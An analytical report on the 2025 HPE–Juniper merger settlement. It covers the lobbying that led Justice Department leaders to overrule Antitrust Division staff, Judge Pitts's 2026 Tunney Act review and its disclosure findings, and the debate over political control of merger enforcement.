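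HPE hired three lobbyists in January 2025. One was William Levi, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin who had been chief of staff to Attorney General Barr in the first Trump administration. Levi testified that after the 2024 election he recommended slates of candidates for the Department's top positions. He said the slates "would certainly have" included Pam Bondi, who became Attorney General. They "probably" also included people on both sides of the coming dispute: Slater, Assefi, and the two officials to whom HPE would later appeal, Chad Mizelle and Stanley Woodward.

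Mike Davis runs the Article III Project, a group that campaigns for conservative judges. He had been Slater's friend for at least eight years and had backed her to lead the Division, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ ‘Perverted Justice’ in HPE Deal, Dismissed Official Says* (2025). When the Department sued HPE, Davis applauded on X, writing, "3 into 2? You must sue." He meant that the merger would reduce the number of major competitors from three to two. He then lobbied for the merger, and Liversidge later had to tell the court that the post was inaccurate.

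Arthur Schwartz reportedly had connections to Vice President JD Vance and the CIA director. He advised HPE on the national-security case for the merger and presented that case to intelligence and defense officials.

Around April 15 Davis met Slater, whom the Senate had just confirmed, and Assefi, by then one of her deputies. They discussed a settlement in which HPE would license some of Juniper's Mist software to a competitor and promise to invest in the United States. Three days later Levi sent Assefi a draft that included an "HPE Invest in America Plan", under which HPE would invest more than $70 billion in the country over five years, expand a factory in Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, and rely more on American manufacturing partners, particularly in Texas. HPE would also give $50 million to university programs in network engineering. These commitments would not have given customers such as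 hospitals and universities another supplier of wireless networks.

On April 30 Davis, Levi and two people from HPE met Assefi at the Metropolitan Club in Washington. John Schultz, HPE's chief operating and legal officer, was there and testified that he left with the impression that Assefi had agreed to settle. The state attorneys general had earlier quoted press reports of "boozy backroom meetings" at a private club. Pitts's account confirms that officials and lobbyists met at a club but mentions no drinking there.

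The next day Jennifer Mellott, one of HPE's outside lawyers, emailed the Department a fuller proposal. It described HPE's promises on visas for foreign workers, educational grants and American jobs as "material terms" of the settlement, which the government could enforce in court.

### A sale or a license

Other officials in the Division did not want a license. A license would let another company use some of Juniper's technology, but HPE would still acquire all of Juniper's customers and market share. Alford testified that the Division told HPE a license was "completely inadequate". At meetings on May 8 and 13, two of Slater's deputies, William Rinner and Mark Hamer, showed no interest in HPE's proposal.

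On May 14 Mellott wrote that HPE would reject any settlement that required it to sell either company's wireless business. Two days later the Division demanded such a sale. HPE would have to sell Juniper's entire "campus and branch" line, which covers networks for large sites and remote offices, and everything Juniper had acquired with Mist. The Division offered to accept less if a particular buyer could replace the lost competition with fewer assets. HPE replied that the businesses were too entangled to separate, and Pitts noted that the states never seriously disputed this.

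HPE told the court that the Division's changes of position had left it "frustrated and confused". The complaint has some substance, because HPE had reason to think that people in the same office were telling it different things. Schultz had understood from the April 15 meeting that Slater and Assefi both supported a license, so the resistance in May surprised him. Alford himself testified that in early May Assefi told Davis the Division would consider the "Invest in America" plan. According to Alford, Slater then told Davis that she "objected vehemently" to including such a plan in a merger settlement.

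Alford also testified that Slater told him about a telephone call with Davis at about this time. According to Alford, she said Davis had told her "I will destroy you" and had threatened her job if she did not approve the settlement. He said she was badly shaken. Alford's testimony was sworn, but his account of what Davis said is second-hand. Pitts attributed the story to Alford, did not find that the threat occurred, and quoted neither Slater's nor Davis's own account of the call.

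By early June the talks were going badly. Rinner wrote to the companies' lawyers that the last meeting had not been productive. On June 4 he said in a public speech, "We do not plan to hash out merger settlements over martinis." He also promised that the Division would not negotiate "off-the-books" relief it could not justify in court.

The same day, HPE improved its offer. In addition to the license, it would sell Instant On, a line of networking products it marketed mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. Liversidge said Instant On had worldwide revenue of about $130 million a year, about $30 million of it from wireless. The states' economist put Instant On's share of the market at issue in the lawsuit at 0.1 percent.

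Slater first joined the formal negotiations on June 5. Alford testified that Rinner dismissed the sale of Instant On as inadequate, that Slater said the Department did not want "bullshit settlements", and that she refused to deal further with HPE's lobbyists. Alford then shook hands with each person in the room and told them, "No more lobbyists. I'm serious." According to HPE, the officials considered the new offer an improvement but were not ready to accept it. On June 10 Rinner repeated the demand for a sale and added that it must include the Mist source code, which HPE could then try to license back from the buyer.

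### Over the Division's head

HPE later told the court that it "decided to appeal to senior DOJ leadership". The Department's leaders are entitled to overrule the Antitrust Division. HPE said it appealed because of the mixed signals and because it believed the Division was not taking the merger's national-security benefits seriously.

On June 18 Levi and Schultz met Mizelle, Bondi's chief of staff. They discussed the approaching trial, national security, and the risk that an activist investor, one who buys shares to force changes at a company, might target HPE. HPE's managers had good reason to worry about such an investor, but this concern has no obvious connection to competition in wireless networks. Mizelle passed the negotiations to Woodward, a counselor to Bondi who later became Associate Attorney General, a post above Slater's.

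Pitts wrote that the Division's staff appear to have stopped taking part in the negotiations after June 10. According to Alford, the staff were still preparing for trial on June 25 when HPE's trial lawyers told them the case had settled. The Department answered that Woodward and the Division "discussed the matter" between June 10 and June 26, and Slater did attend an internal meeting with him around June 23. Both accounts may be accurate, since Woodward could have consulted the Division without letting it negotiate. Su described the process to Pitts as "contentious, hard-fought negotiation" and said it was not unusual to keep a channel open for settlement while both sides prepared for trial.

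The Department's main public justification was national security. In August 2025 a spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the Department had settled on the merits, "including national security concerns raised directly to Department leadership by the intelligence community". HPE had similarly argued to Slater on June 5 that a larger domestic company, a so-called national champion, would serve American security, but she disagreed.

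By then HPE had taken its case to the security agencies. On May 21 Schwartz and Schultz met the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, and then Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy. Schwartz later spoke to the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe. Schultz and HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, talked to the chief information officer of the National Security Agency, and others at HPE talked to people connected to the National Security Council. HPE listed none of these contacts in the disclosure the Tunney Act requires. Around the time of the settlement, Ratcliffe and other intelligence officials reportedly expressed support for HPE.

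The company that needed the intelligence officials' support had been lobbying them for a month, so the Department cannot fairly present their view as an independent warning. The officials may still have been sincerely persuaded, and they may have known things the Antitrust Division did not. The Department also relied on their view less once it had to defend the settlement in court. Su told Pitts that national security had no bearing on whether the settlement met the legal test, and that such concerns "may have been in the background" when officials decided to settle.

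### The last drafts and the final terms

On June 26 HPE sent a draft that offered the license and a promise not to raise prices for twelve months, except for inflation. Schultz then talked with Woodward and one of his advisers. At 4:54 the next morning HPE sent a new draft that restored the sale of Instant On, added a $70 million fine if HPE broke the promise on prices, and raised funding for university programs to $75 million.

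At 7:08 that evening Schultz emailed Woodward HPE's draft of the competitive impact statement, in which the government explains why it is settling. He acknowledged that the Department usually writes it, but thought a draft might be useful. Rinner testified that the Department took out the price promise and made no other significant change.

Rinner, who had spent weeks arguing against these terms, sent the revised papers to HPE's lawyer at 9:58 p.m. HPE filed them overnight because Rinner lacked credentials for the court's electronic system. The trial had been due to start on July 9, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Settles Merger Case Over HPE’s $13 Billion Juniper Deal* (2025).

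In the statement, the Department assured the public that the settlement would achieve "all or substantially all" of the relief that the government could have won in court. The Department often uses this phrase, but its own lawyer, Su, contradicted it in March 2026 by telling Pitts that the government would have asked for the sale of Juniper's campus and branch business if it had won at trial. The settlement let HPE keep that business.

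HPE had to sell Instant On worldwide, to a buyer acceptable to the Department of Justice. It also had to auction a license to the source code of "AI Ops for Mist", the software that monitors a wireless network and traces the causes of poor performance. The license is perpetual and does not include the Mist trademark. It is not exclusive, so HPE can keep using the code. The Department's *Amended Proposed Final Judgment* lets the licensee hire up to 30 of Juniper's engineers and 25 of its salespeople. HPE must provide technical support for a year, which may be extended by six months. If HPE fails to complete either transaction on time, a court-appointed trustee takes over. Under the original version of the judgment, HPE would also have to license the code to a second company if it received more than one bid above $8 million.

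These are essentially the terms HPE offered on June 4 and the Division rejected on June 5. Woodward got HPE to restore Instant On, which the company had left out of its June 26 draft, but he did not get it to sell more than it had already offered.

The price promise, the fine and the "Invest in America" plan disappeared in the last exchange of drafts. Schultz assumed that officials did not want to set a precedent. Some members of Congress and advocacy groups suspected that HPE had made its investment promises privately instead. HPE told the court that "there is no side deal", and Su said that the states' investigation had shown the same. Pitts cited no evidence of a side deal. HPE had also written these promises into drafts of a public court judgment, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted a secret bargain. Whoever removed the three terms made the settlement more defensible, because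 it then dealt only with competition in networking.

In its announcement, HPE (2025) quoted Neri as saying the agreement "preserves the intended benefits of this deal". HPE completed the purchase on July 2, according to TechTarget's *DOJ clears road for HPE's $14B Juniper Networks acquisition* (2025), eight days before the Department published the settlement for comment.

### The dismissals and Alford's speech

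The Department dismissed Alford and Rinner on July 28, a month after the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top DOJ Antitrust Officials Removed Over HPE-Juniper Settlement* (2025). Mizelle had reportedly placed both men on leave. The Department gave "insubordination" as the reason for the dismissals, and Senate Democrats alleged improper political influence.

Alford testified that he learned after his dismissal of a plan to fire him and Rinner "as punishment for objecting to the settlement", and that Slater, who stayed on until February 2026, had told him Davis "took credit" for the firings. Both claims are secondhand. Still, his explanation and the Department's may refer to the same behavior, since a superior who has decided to settle can easily regard a deputy's continued objections as insubordination.

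On August 18 Alford gave a speech, *The Rule of Law Versus the Rule of Lobbyists* (Alford, 2025), at a technology conference in Aspen, Colorado. He said that, in his opinion, Mizelle and Woodward had "perverted justice and acted inconsistent with the rule of law". He said he had concluded from regular meetings with Mizelle that Mizelle made key decisions according to whether a request came from a "MAGA friend". He accused Davis and Schwartz of trading on their relationships with powerful people for what were reportedly million-dollar success fees, and he also criticized Levi. He asked the court to investigate the settlement and block the merger, and told his audience that they would hope for the same if they knew what he knew.

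Alford was careful about whom he accused. He said he had "absolutely no reason to think" that the White House was involved, and he did not suspect Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche, whom he had met almost every week. He did not object to lobbyists who know the subject and try to inform officials about it. He also spoke of bribes, silver cups and thirty pieces of silver, but he did not say that any official had taken money. He said he was limited in what he could reveal, so the speech contains much more opinion than evidence. His later testimony is far more useful because it includes dates, meetings and quotations.

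He was less consistent about how far the problem went. In the speech he said that cases were "being resolved based on political connections, not the legal merits", and that he and his colleagues had asked their superiors to call off lobbyists in various matters. When an audience member asked about this, he said it was "not a systemic problem" but "a personnel problem", and praised some of the Department's other recent settlements.

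The Department made its national-security argument, and its spokesperson also called the speech "the delusional musings of a disgruntled ex". Semafor's *Ex-DOJ employee fires back at MAGA deregulation lobbyists* (2025) reports that a spokesman also called Alford "the James Comey of antitrust", a reference to the FBI director whom Trump fired in 2017. Davis and Levi declined to comment to Bloomberg Law.

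HPE responded in a February 2026 court filing, maintaining that the negotiations were irrelevant to the review but had been entirely appropriate, as summarized in MLex's *HPE files statement in support of US motion for entry of final judgement* (2026). It said the states had only "vague and inaccurate accusations", as quoted in Koenig's *HPE Backs DOJ Bid For Final Merger Deal Approval* (2026). By then the evidence included emails, draft agreements and the testimony of HPE's own chief legal officer, so that description was no longer fair.

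The day after Pitts approved the settlement, a senior Division official called the states' challenge a "politically motivated charade" based on "rumored disagreements", according to MLex's *'Politically motivated charade' on HPE-Juniper should end now, US DOJ official says* (2026). The official correctly said that no customer had objected during the public comment period. But Pitts had just confirmed the disagreements, writing that the Department's leaders "overrode the opinions of the Antitrust Division staff" and that the public would never have learned this if the states had not stepped in.

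## The court's review of the settlement, 2025 to 2026

The HPE–Juniper settlement needed the approval of Judge P. Casey Pitts, a Biden appointee in San Jose. The Tunney Act required him to decide whether it was in the public interest, but he could have relied only on filings from the Justice Department and HPE, which both wanted it approved. Nobody in the case had a reason to point out the settlement's faults until twelve states and the District of Columbia asked to join in October 2025.

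### How the states joined the case

The states wanted documents and testimony about how the settlement came about, a hearing with witnesses, and a halt to the integration of the two companies while Pitts reviewed the settlement. HPE and the Department opposed these requests. HPE's lawyer, Samuel Liversidge, wrote that the companies did not want to become "collateral damage in a political proxy war", according to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. He meant a war between Democratic attorneys general and a Republican Justice Department, or between officials inside the Department. The Department told Pitts to ignore the "politicians and advocacy groups" that objected, and argued that their concerns about lobbying were outside the scope of his review, according to *DOJ Defends HPE Merger Deal As 'Prudent Compromise'* (Koenig, 2025).

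Outsiders can join a federal lawsuit in two main ways. A judge must admit an applicant if the case may impair the applicant's interest and no existing party adequately represents that interest. A judge may also admit an applicant whose claim shares a question of law or fact with the case, which is called permissive intervention. Pitts admitted the states by permissive intervention on November 18 and gave his reasons two weeks later in the *Order Granting Motion for Intervention* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

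Pitts held that the states had no right to join the case because the settlement would not stop them from suing HPE themselves. The states had warned that if one of them later won an order breaking up the merged company, a competitor might already hold a license to Juniper's software under a federal judgment, and Juniper would then return to the market weaker than before. Pitts said that he could add a clause to the judgment to prevent this conflict and would consider doing so, but he did not return to the idea when he ruled in August 2026.

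The Department's lawyer conceded that the Department would not adequately protect the states' interest. HPE still argued for an almost irrebuttable presumption that the federal government represents the public in antitrust cases. Pitts answered that Congress passed the Tunney Act because it did not trust that presumption when the government settles. He added that if HPE wanted to rely on the presumption, it was implicitly inviting him to ask whether the settlement came from a regular and principled process.

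The Department also conceded that the states' claims overlapped with its lawsuit, which was enough for permissive intervention. HPE objected that the states had no claim, since they had not decided whether to sue. The states responded by adopting the government's original complaint and pressing its allegations against the Department's wishes. Pitts let them take part as parties, but only in the review of the settlement. To challenge the merger itself in his court, they would have to file a separate motion.

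### What the states could find out

The states wanted something like a mini-trial with months of fact-finding, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Pitts granted part of this. In December he ruled that the way officials reached a settlement could be relevant, but mainly so far as it "bears upon the adequacy of the proposed judgment", as quoted in MLex's *US states' can seek discovery about DOJ role in HPE-Juniper deal* (2025). This limit later hurt the states considerably.

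On February 2, 2026, the judge allowed the states to question HPE's lobbyists William Levi, Mike Davis and Arthur Schwartz under oath, according to Bloomberg Law's *HPE Judge Allows Depositions of Company Lawyers, Advisers* (2026). Two weeks later, he let HPE withhold, at least temporarily, the names of companies bidding for the assets it had to sell. He also refused to postpone key deadlines, even though former Justice Department officials were resisting subpoenas. *States Hit Discovery Roadblocks In HPE Merger Fight With DOJ* (Atkins, 2026) reported both decisions.

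The resulting record has gaps. In his August ruling, Pitts cited testimony from Roger Alford, William Rinner, Levi, Davis and HPE's John Schultz. He cited none from Schwartz, from Gail Slater, who headed the Antitrust Division, or from Chad Mizelle and Stanley Woodward, the senior officials who had taken the case away from her. The Department also claimed privilege over internal emails and supplied only a log describing them in general terms. Pitts could tell from the log that Division lawyers had discussed a settlement with Mizelle and Woodward in early May 2025, but not what anyone had written. The public therefore knows much more about what HPE asked for than about why Woodward agreed.

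### Why the companies could keep integrating

The Tunney Act delays the entry of a consent decree but does not make the companies wait to merge. HPE bought Juniper within a week of the settlement's filing. In November the states asked Pitts to stop any further integration until he had finished his review.

On January 8, 2026, the judge refused the states' request for a hold separate order, saying that nobody had produced evidence that one was needed (Bloomberg Law's *HPE-Juniper Integration Allowed as Judge Reviews Settlement* (2026)). MLex's *HPE-Juniper judge explains denying states’ bid for hold separate order* (2026) summarizes the written reasons he gave later that month. The proposed order would have halted integration across all of HPE's and Juniper's businesses, although the lawsuit concerned only wireless networks for large organizations. The states had also waited until months after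 he authorized the companies to begin integrating. The injuries they feared had "almost certainly already occurred", and they had not identified any further harm likely to occur before he could rule.

This was a fair assessment of a weak motion. But HPE had owned Juniper for over thirteen months when Pitts ruled. If most of the harm from a merger comes in its first months, a review that takes more than a year cannot prevent that harm, and companies have a strong reason to close their deals quickly.

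### Two violations and no penalty

On August 12, Judge Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that HPE and the Department had each broken the Act's disclosure rules.

HPE had to report its contacts with federal officials about the settlement. Its list gave five dates on which its executives or advisers had met Department officials. It left out Schwartz, and with him HPE's approaches to the CIA, the Defense Department and other security officials. HPE argued that those conversations were not about the settlement, but Pitts pointed out that the Act covers any communication "concerning or relevant to" the proposal. HPE had told these officials that the merger would serve national security, and the Department then publicly cited national security as a reason for settling, so it is hard to see how the conversations were irrelevant.

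The Department had to describe the alternatives it had considered, and it told the public that the only one was a full trial. It had also considered a much larger sale of assets, HPE's "Invest in America" plan, and a promise not to raise prices for a year. The Department said it needed to list only the final options open to it when it settled, and HPE said only "realistic options" counted. Pitts held that the statute covers what the government considered, whether or not the defendant would have accepted it. In his view the Department had failed even their own narrower tests, because the investment plan and the price promise were both in the draft that HPE sent less than 24 hours before the settlement was filed.

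Pitts's only precedent from his own appeals court on the consequences of such violations was *United States v. Bechtel*, the 1981 case about late responses to public comments. A party to that settlement had tried to use the delay to get out of it, and the appeals court refused. The court reasoned that nobody had shown any harm from the delay, and that the public would gain far more from the decree than it would lose if the court seemed to condone a wrong.

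Pitts acknowledged that the omissions in his case were riskier than a late filing because they made it harder for the public to evaluate the settlement. But the states had since uncovered the missing facts. He concluded that the omissions had caused no prejudice and did not, on their own, prevent him from approving the settlement.

This reasoning leaves very little of the duty to disclose, because nobody can object to an omission that stays hidden, and discovering one counts as curing it. Here the cure was also incomplete. The 60-day comment period had ended in September 2025, months before the states took testimony, so members of the public had commented on a settlement whose official description was wrong. The Act lets a judge take any other action he considers appropriate in the public interest, which arguably includes ordering a corrected statement and a second round of comments, but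 Pitts did not discuss that option.

### Why a bad process was not enough

Pitts held that he could not reject a settlement solely because of how the parties had reached it, without considering whether its terms were adequate. Nearly all the factors judges must weigh under the Act relate to competition. One refers to a judgment's impact "upon the public generally". Pitts acknowledged the states' concerns about good governance and backroom deals but held that they did not belong under that factor either. He wrote that anyone who alleges wrongdoing by officials or by HPE should pursue it through independent legal or political action.

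This is a defensible reading of the statute. The test under the Act is what will happen if the judge enters the decree, and officials' motives don't determine whether the terms they agree to are useful.

How a settlement was reached can still bear on whether it is adequate, though Pitts did not fully work out how. Judges give weight to the government's opinion that a settlement is adequate because they assume that knowledgeable people formed it. Here, the leaders of the Antitrust Division had rejected essentially the same terms, and the official who accepted them had taken over the negotiations only about two days earlier. Pitts said he would give the Department's view the deference due to "an experienced agency". He did not say whether he should defer less because the Department's leaders had overruled its antitrust specialists. On Rinner's repeated rejections of the software license, he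 said only that a settlement did not have to reproduce Juniper's position in the market.

### The market figures

The parties did not dispute the definition of the market, and their experts' estimates were close.

| | Government's expert | HPE's expert | Level at which a merger is presumed illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined share of HPE and Juniper | 26.7% | 27.1% | 30% (courts) |
| Rise in the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index | 343 | 331 | more than 100 (2023 guidelines) |
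| Index after the merger | 3,874 | 3,364 | above 1,800 (2023 guidelines) |

The 30 percent level comes from the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*. Pitts noted that the justices had expressly warned against inferring that a merger with a smaller share was lawful. The concentration figures were well above the agencies' thresholds, including the more lenient ones in the 2010 guidelines.

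When two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their market shares. The government expert's figures therefore imply that HPE had about 16 percent of the market and Juniper about 11 percent. Juniper's implied share is higher than the 7 to 9 percent given in the Department's public notice. Other figures in the ruling show that Juniper was still gaining share, with 10.7 percent of the North American market by 2024.

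Carl Shapiro, the states' economist, warned that Cisco and HPE might compete less hard once Juniper was gone, including for each other's customers. HPE argued that a larger company could challenge Cisco more effectively. Pitts cited several decisions that had rejected this kind of argument, but he thought it gave HPE some basis for a defense at trial. He also noted that the main precedent the states relied on, an Idaho health-care merger, had raised the index by 1,607 points to 6,219. He concluded that the HPE merger might well produce enough concentration to establish a violation unless HPE rebutted the case, but that the government might still lose.

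The settlement barely changed these numbers. Instant On, the business HPE had to sell, had 0.1 percent of the market. If it went to a company new to the market, the index would fall by about 5 points, after a rise of more than 330.

In March 2026 Pitts asked the Department's lawyer, Henry Su, why he should not regard the sale as creating only the appearance of a structural remedy, according to the hearing transcript of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Su replied that a real business was changing hands and that competitors could use it. By August Pitts had partly accepted this argument. HPE had shown that Instant On already had some larger customers, such as Domino's Pizza and T-Mobile, and that other suppliers had started with small businesses and expanded to larger ones. Pitts thought the sale would increase "to at least some small extent" the chance that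 a newcomer could do the same.

The software license was potentially worth more, because Mist's software had made Juniper a threat. The states objected that the licensee would not get Mist's user interface or its ability to repair faults automatically. Their technical expert, Aanjhan Ranganathan, added that the software needed 12 to 24 months of past data to give reliable results. HPE's chief AI officer, Bob Friday, replied that one to four weeks of data was enough and that the license covered the core functions. Pitts largely accepted HPE's account. In March, he had asked Su whether the Department disagreed with the states' expert about what the license contained. Su deferred to HPE's lawyers, even though the Department was asking Pitts to approve the remedy.

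### The comparison that decided the case

Pitts wrote that blocking the merger would clearly protect competition better than the settlement, but he had no power to block it. If he rejected the settlement, the Department could go to trial and lose, or it could drop the lawsuit without his permission. Federal prosecutors, by contrast, need a judge's permission to drop a criminal charge. Pitts saw "at least a reasonable chance" that the Department would drop the lawsuit, leaving HPE with Juniper and no conditions. He approved the settlement because it was better than that outcome.

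He had worried about this reasoning in March, when he asked Su whether he had to approve any remedy, however inadequate, because "something is better than nothing". Su proposed a slightly more demanding test, under which a settlement must have a factual foundation and be "reasonably acceptable".

A judge needs some idea of how likely each outcome is, as well as evidence that the settlement is better than no remedy. In a hypothetical case, blocking the merger would preserve 100 units of competition, an unconditional merger would preserve none, and the settlement would preserve ten. If the Department were certain to go to trial after a rejection and had an even chance of winning, rejection would preserve 50 units on average, and the judge should reject the settlement. If there were only a one in ten chance that the Department would go to trial, rejection would preserve five units on average,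 and the judge should approve the settlement. The right decision therefore depends heavily on whether the Department is willing to try the case. The Department decides that itself, and if it is certain to give up, even a trivial remedy would justify approval under this test.

Pitts did not estimate these odds. In his defense, any estimate of what the Department would do next would have been a guess, and the law requires only that a settlement be "within the reaches of the public interest", not that it be the option with the best expected outcome. There were also good grounds for expecting a dismissal, because the Department's leaders had already overruled their subordinates in order to settle, and Liversidge said the Division's staff had recommended against suing.

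Pitts's omission of renegotiation is harder to defend. He described the Department's choices after a rejection as trial or surrender, but the Department and HPE had already amended the settlement once in response to public comments, removing a clause that limited how many Juniper employees the licensee could try to recruit. A rejection might have led to further improvements, but it might also have changed nothing, because HPE already owned Juniper and had little to fear from a government that wanted to end the case.

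There is also an argument for refusing to sign even if the Department would then have dropped the lawsuit. Pitts wrote that the executive branch has no authority to issue binding court orders and that he had to exercise independent judgment before issuing one on its behalf. A refusal would have forced the Department's leaders to try the case or drop it openly, without a judge's finding that the result served the public. If they dropped it, customers would have lost the sale of Instant On and the software license. That would be a serious objection if the remedies were substantial, but by Pitts's own account they would help only to a limited extent.

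Under his approach, a judge could still reject a decree that was too vague to enforce or that reduced competition further, for instance by sending the divested business to Cisco. But a test that mainly excludes settlements worse than no settlement is not much stricter than the "mockery" standard that Congress repudiated in 2004.

### Criticism of the ruling and the Department's reply

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, complained that Pitts had approved the settlement "under duress" after the Trump administration "threatened to dismiss the lawsuit" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* (2026)). That overstates the ruling, in which Pitts described dismissal as a possibility but did not find that anyone had threatened it. The actual ruling is more troubling for the Tunney Act than Bonta's account, because the government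 can drop almost any civil case and officials can therefore rely on the same reasoning without making a threat.

Legal experts asked whether the Act was now a dead letter, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026). Shubha Ghosh of Syracuse University's law school seems to have been more hopeful, counting the Act's "continued viability" among the lessons of the case in *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons*. The court rejected each of the states' substantive challenges, as HPE's law firm, Gibson Dunn, announced, but Pitts also agreed with the states about both disclosure violations and accepted that the settlement would not fully repair the damage to competition.

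The Department had made its most forceful case in March, when Charles Beller, a senior Division official, told Pitts that the states had turned the review into a "media circus" and that all their discovery had produced "a dog that didn't bark". Pitts's later findings about the undisclosed contacts and alternatives undercut the second remark. Beller argued more persuasively that almost no settlement of a case already in court could survive the standard the states proposed, and that the government would have little reason to settle if it had to obtain everything it might win at trial. Pitts agreed that a settlement can fall short of full relief, and that the executive branch decides whether and how to pursue a case. Those points explain why he could not order a trial, but not why he had to approve the settlement.

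The best reply to the critics is that the review exposed what had happened. Pitts called the states' work "an invaluable public service", and without it there would be no sworn account of the negotiations. But he did not have to admit the states or let them question anyone. If he had refused, the official record would have consisted of HPE's incomplete list of meetings and an impact statement that HPE had largely drafted.

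### The sale, the license and the states' options

While the settlement was open for comment, the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, criticized it for letting HPE complete the merger before it had a buyer for Instant On. The concern was justified, because by March 2026 HPE was struggling to interest buyers and the highest bid was $15 million, according to The Star's *Hewlett Packard struggles with asset sale required in antitrust deal* (2026). Liversidge had put the business's worldwide revenue at about $130 million a year. The low bids may mean that the business is worth little to a competitor, but bidders also have an interest in paying as little as possible to a company that has to sell. The states also cited the bids for the software license as a sign that the license was of little use, but Pitts gave that evidence no weight either way, partly because of the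 bidders' adversarial position.

Both auctions were still running in March, and Su urged Pitts to approve the settlement quickly so that competitors could put the assets to use. HPE had five days from notice of the judgment's entry to sell Instant On, after which the Department could ask for a trustee to take over the sale. It is unclear whether HPE has completed either transaction.

No one appears to have appealed the August ruling, and the deadline has probably passed, since parties normally have 60 days to appeal in civil cases involving the United States. No state appears to have filed its own suit against the merger either, although Pitts wrote that states were still free to do so. A state that sued now could use the evidence from the review, but it would be asking a judge to separate two companies that have been combining their operations since summer 2025.

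## Political control of merger enforcement, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 Stanley Woodward settled the HPE–Juniper case on terms that the Antitrust Division's leaders had rejected. A year later he was running the Division, and critics had accused officials of treating well-connected companies leniently in several other matters. Woodward answered in September 2026 that political appointees have a duty to make these decisions. His argument is serious and does not depend on what happened in the HPE case.

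### Who ran the Division after Slater

Gail Slater remained head of the Division for more than six months after the Department fired her deputies Roger Alford and William Rinner. In January 2026 Woodward reportedly told the Division's political appointees to cancel their public appearances, and several names disappeared from conference programs, according to Vasant's *US DOJ Antitrust Division's top enforcers barred from public events* (2026). The White House ousted Slater the next month, according to The Capitol Forum's *FCC General Counsel Candeub Emerges as Leading Contender* (2026).

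The record of Omeed Assefi, who became acting head, does not fully support either side's story. By HPE's account he had overruled the Division's staff to sue HPE, but he had also discussed a settlement with its lobbyists. *DOJ Antitrust Head Tells Staff* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in March he said he ignored criticism of the Division and told his staff to do the same. Yet in May, in *Shirley Temple Antitrust*, a speech at New York University, Assefi thanked Rinner, called him a good friend and told him, "We miss you." The title probably alludes to Rinner's promise not to settle mergers over martinis, since a Shirley Temple is a cocktail without alcohol.

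Assefi left in June. CBS News reported that he had long planned to leave then because his first child was due, so his departure is poor evidence of another purge. That month, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed a memo that let Woodward exercise the powers of the Assistant Attorney General for antitrust, as Rajan (2026) reported for Reuters. The Senate confirmed Blanche as Attorney General on August 8, 50 to 49, according to Roll Call's *Todd Blanche confirmed by Senate as attorney general* (2026).

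Woodward took over the Antitrust Division in late June without a formal announcement, White House action or consultation with the Senate, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. On July 21 President Trump nominated Adam Candeub, general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, as the Division's permanent head (Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Nominates FCC Lawyer Adam Candeub to Head Antitrust Division at Justice* (2026)). In a letter, a group of former Department leaders urged senators to confirm him promptly (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nomination of Adam Candeub as Assistant Attorney General, Antitrust Division* (2026)). Several Democrats challenged his independence at his hearing on August 5, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence*. Woodward still oversaw the Division in late September, and it is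 unclear whether the Senate has confirmed Candeub since.

When Woodward took over, the Division lost a level of review. In 2025 HPE had to appeal to officials above the Division's leaders, whose resistance produced the emails, rejected offers and testimony that later reached Judge Pitts. If the same official runs the Division and supervises it, a company needs to persuade only him, and there may be no rejected offer to find. One advantage of the arrangement is that it is clear who is responsible.

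In October Woodward tried to recruit some of the Division's lawyers for temporary work in a new fraud division. He also told them to come to him if they had a problem with a judge, according to CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail*.

### The case for political control

At a Fordham Law School conference on September 17, Woodward defended the role of political appointees. He said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" if the Department's leaders merely deferred to unelected officials (Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*).

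The President starts with a strong legal claim to control merger enforcement. The Constitution vests the executive power in him, and the antitrust statutes require government lawyers to bring cases under the Attorney General's direction. Career staff have no authority of their own to sue or settle. The Supreme Court has also weakened the independence of the FTC, which is now as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

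Political control also makes merger enforcement accountable to voters. A merger case depends on a forecast, so officials have to decide how many harmless mergers they are willing to block to stop a harmful one. Economists can estimate the risks on each side, but how to weigh them is a political choice, and voters can remove a president who makes it badly but not a career economist. *DOJ pushes back against state antitrust enforcement* (Primack, 2026) reports Woodward's argument that federal executives and state officials both have roles that voters have validated.

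Senior officials can also weigh matters outside the Division's expertise. If a merger would help an American company compete with Huawei, the intelligence agencies may know more about the benefit than antitrust lawyers do, and someone above both has to settle any disagreement between them.

Finally, the staff can be wrong, and they do not always agree with one another, as the automaker inquiry showed. If critics of the HPE settlement think appointees were wrong to overrule specialists in June 2025, they should presumably also object to Assefi's decision that January, when he reportedly overruled the staff in order to sue.

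### Setting policy and deciding by access

Critics can object to merger decisions that depend on who asks while accepting that elected leaders may set antitrust policy. Those leaders can decide to challenge fewer mergers, prefer settlements to trials, or give more weight to national security, and they may overrule the staff in a hard case. But a policy applies to any company in the same position.

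Alford made this distinction in his testimony on Live Nation to a House committee. He quoted a statement of the Department's principles, under which its judgments "must be impartial and insulated from political influence". Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, appealed to the same ideal in his speech *2026 ABA Antitrust Spring Meeting* (2026). He praised Edward Levi, who rebuilt the Justice Department after Watergate, for deciding cases on the merits and treating everyone equally.

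Woodward's constitutional argument does not refute this objection. The Constitution lets the Attorney General reject the staff's advice, but it also lets him follow that advice in every case. His authority to decide also does not determine which reasons are good. Similarly, a president may lawfully appoint someone as ambassador because they are friends, and voters may still object.

The argument from accountability also has a practical weakness. Voters choose a president on many issues at once, and they can punish a bad merger decision only if they learn about it. Without the states' investigation, the public would not have learned how HPE had lobbied security officials.

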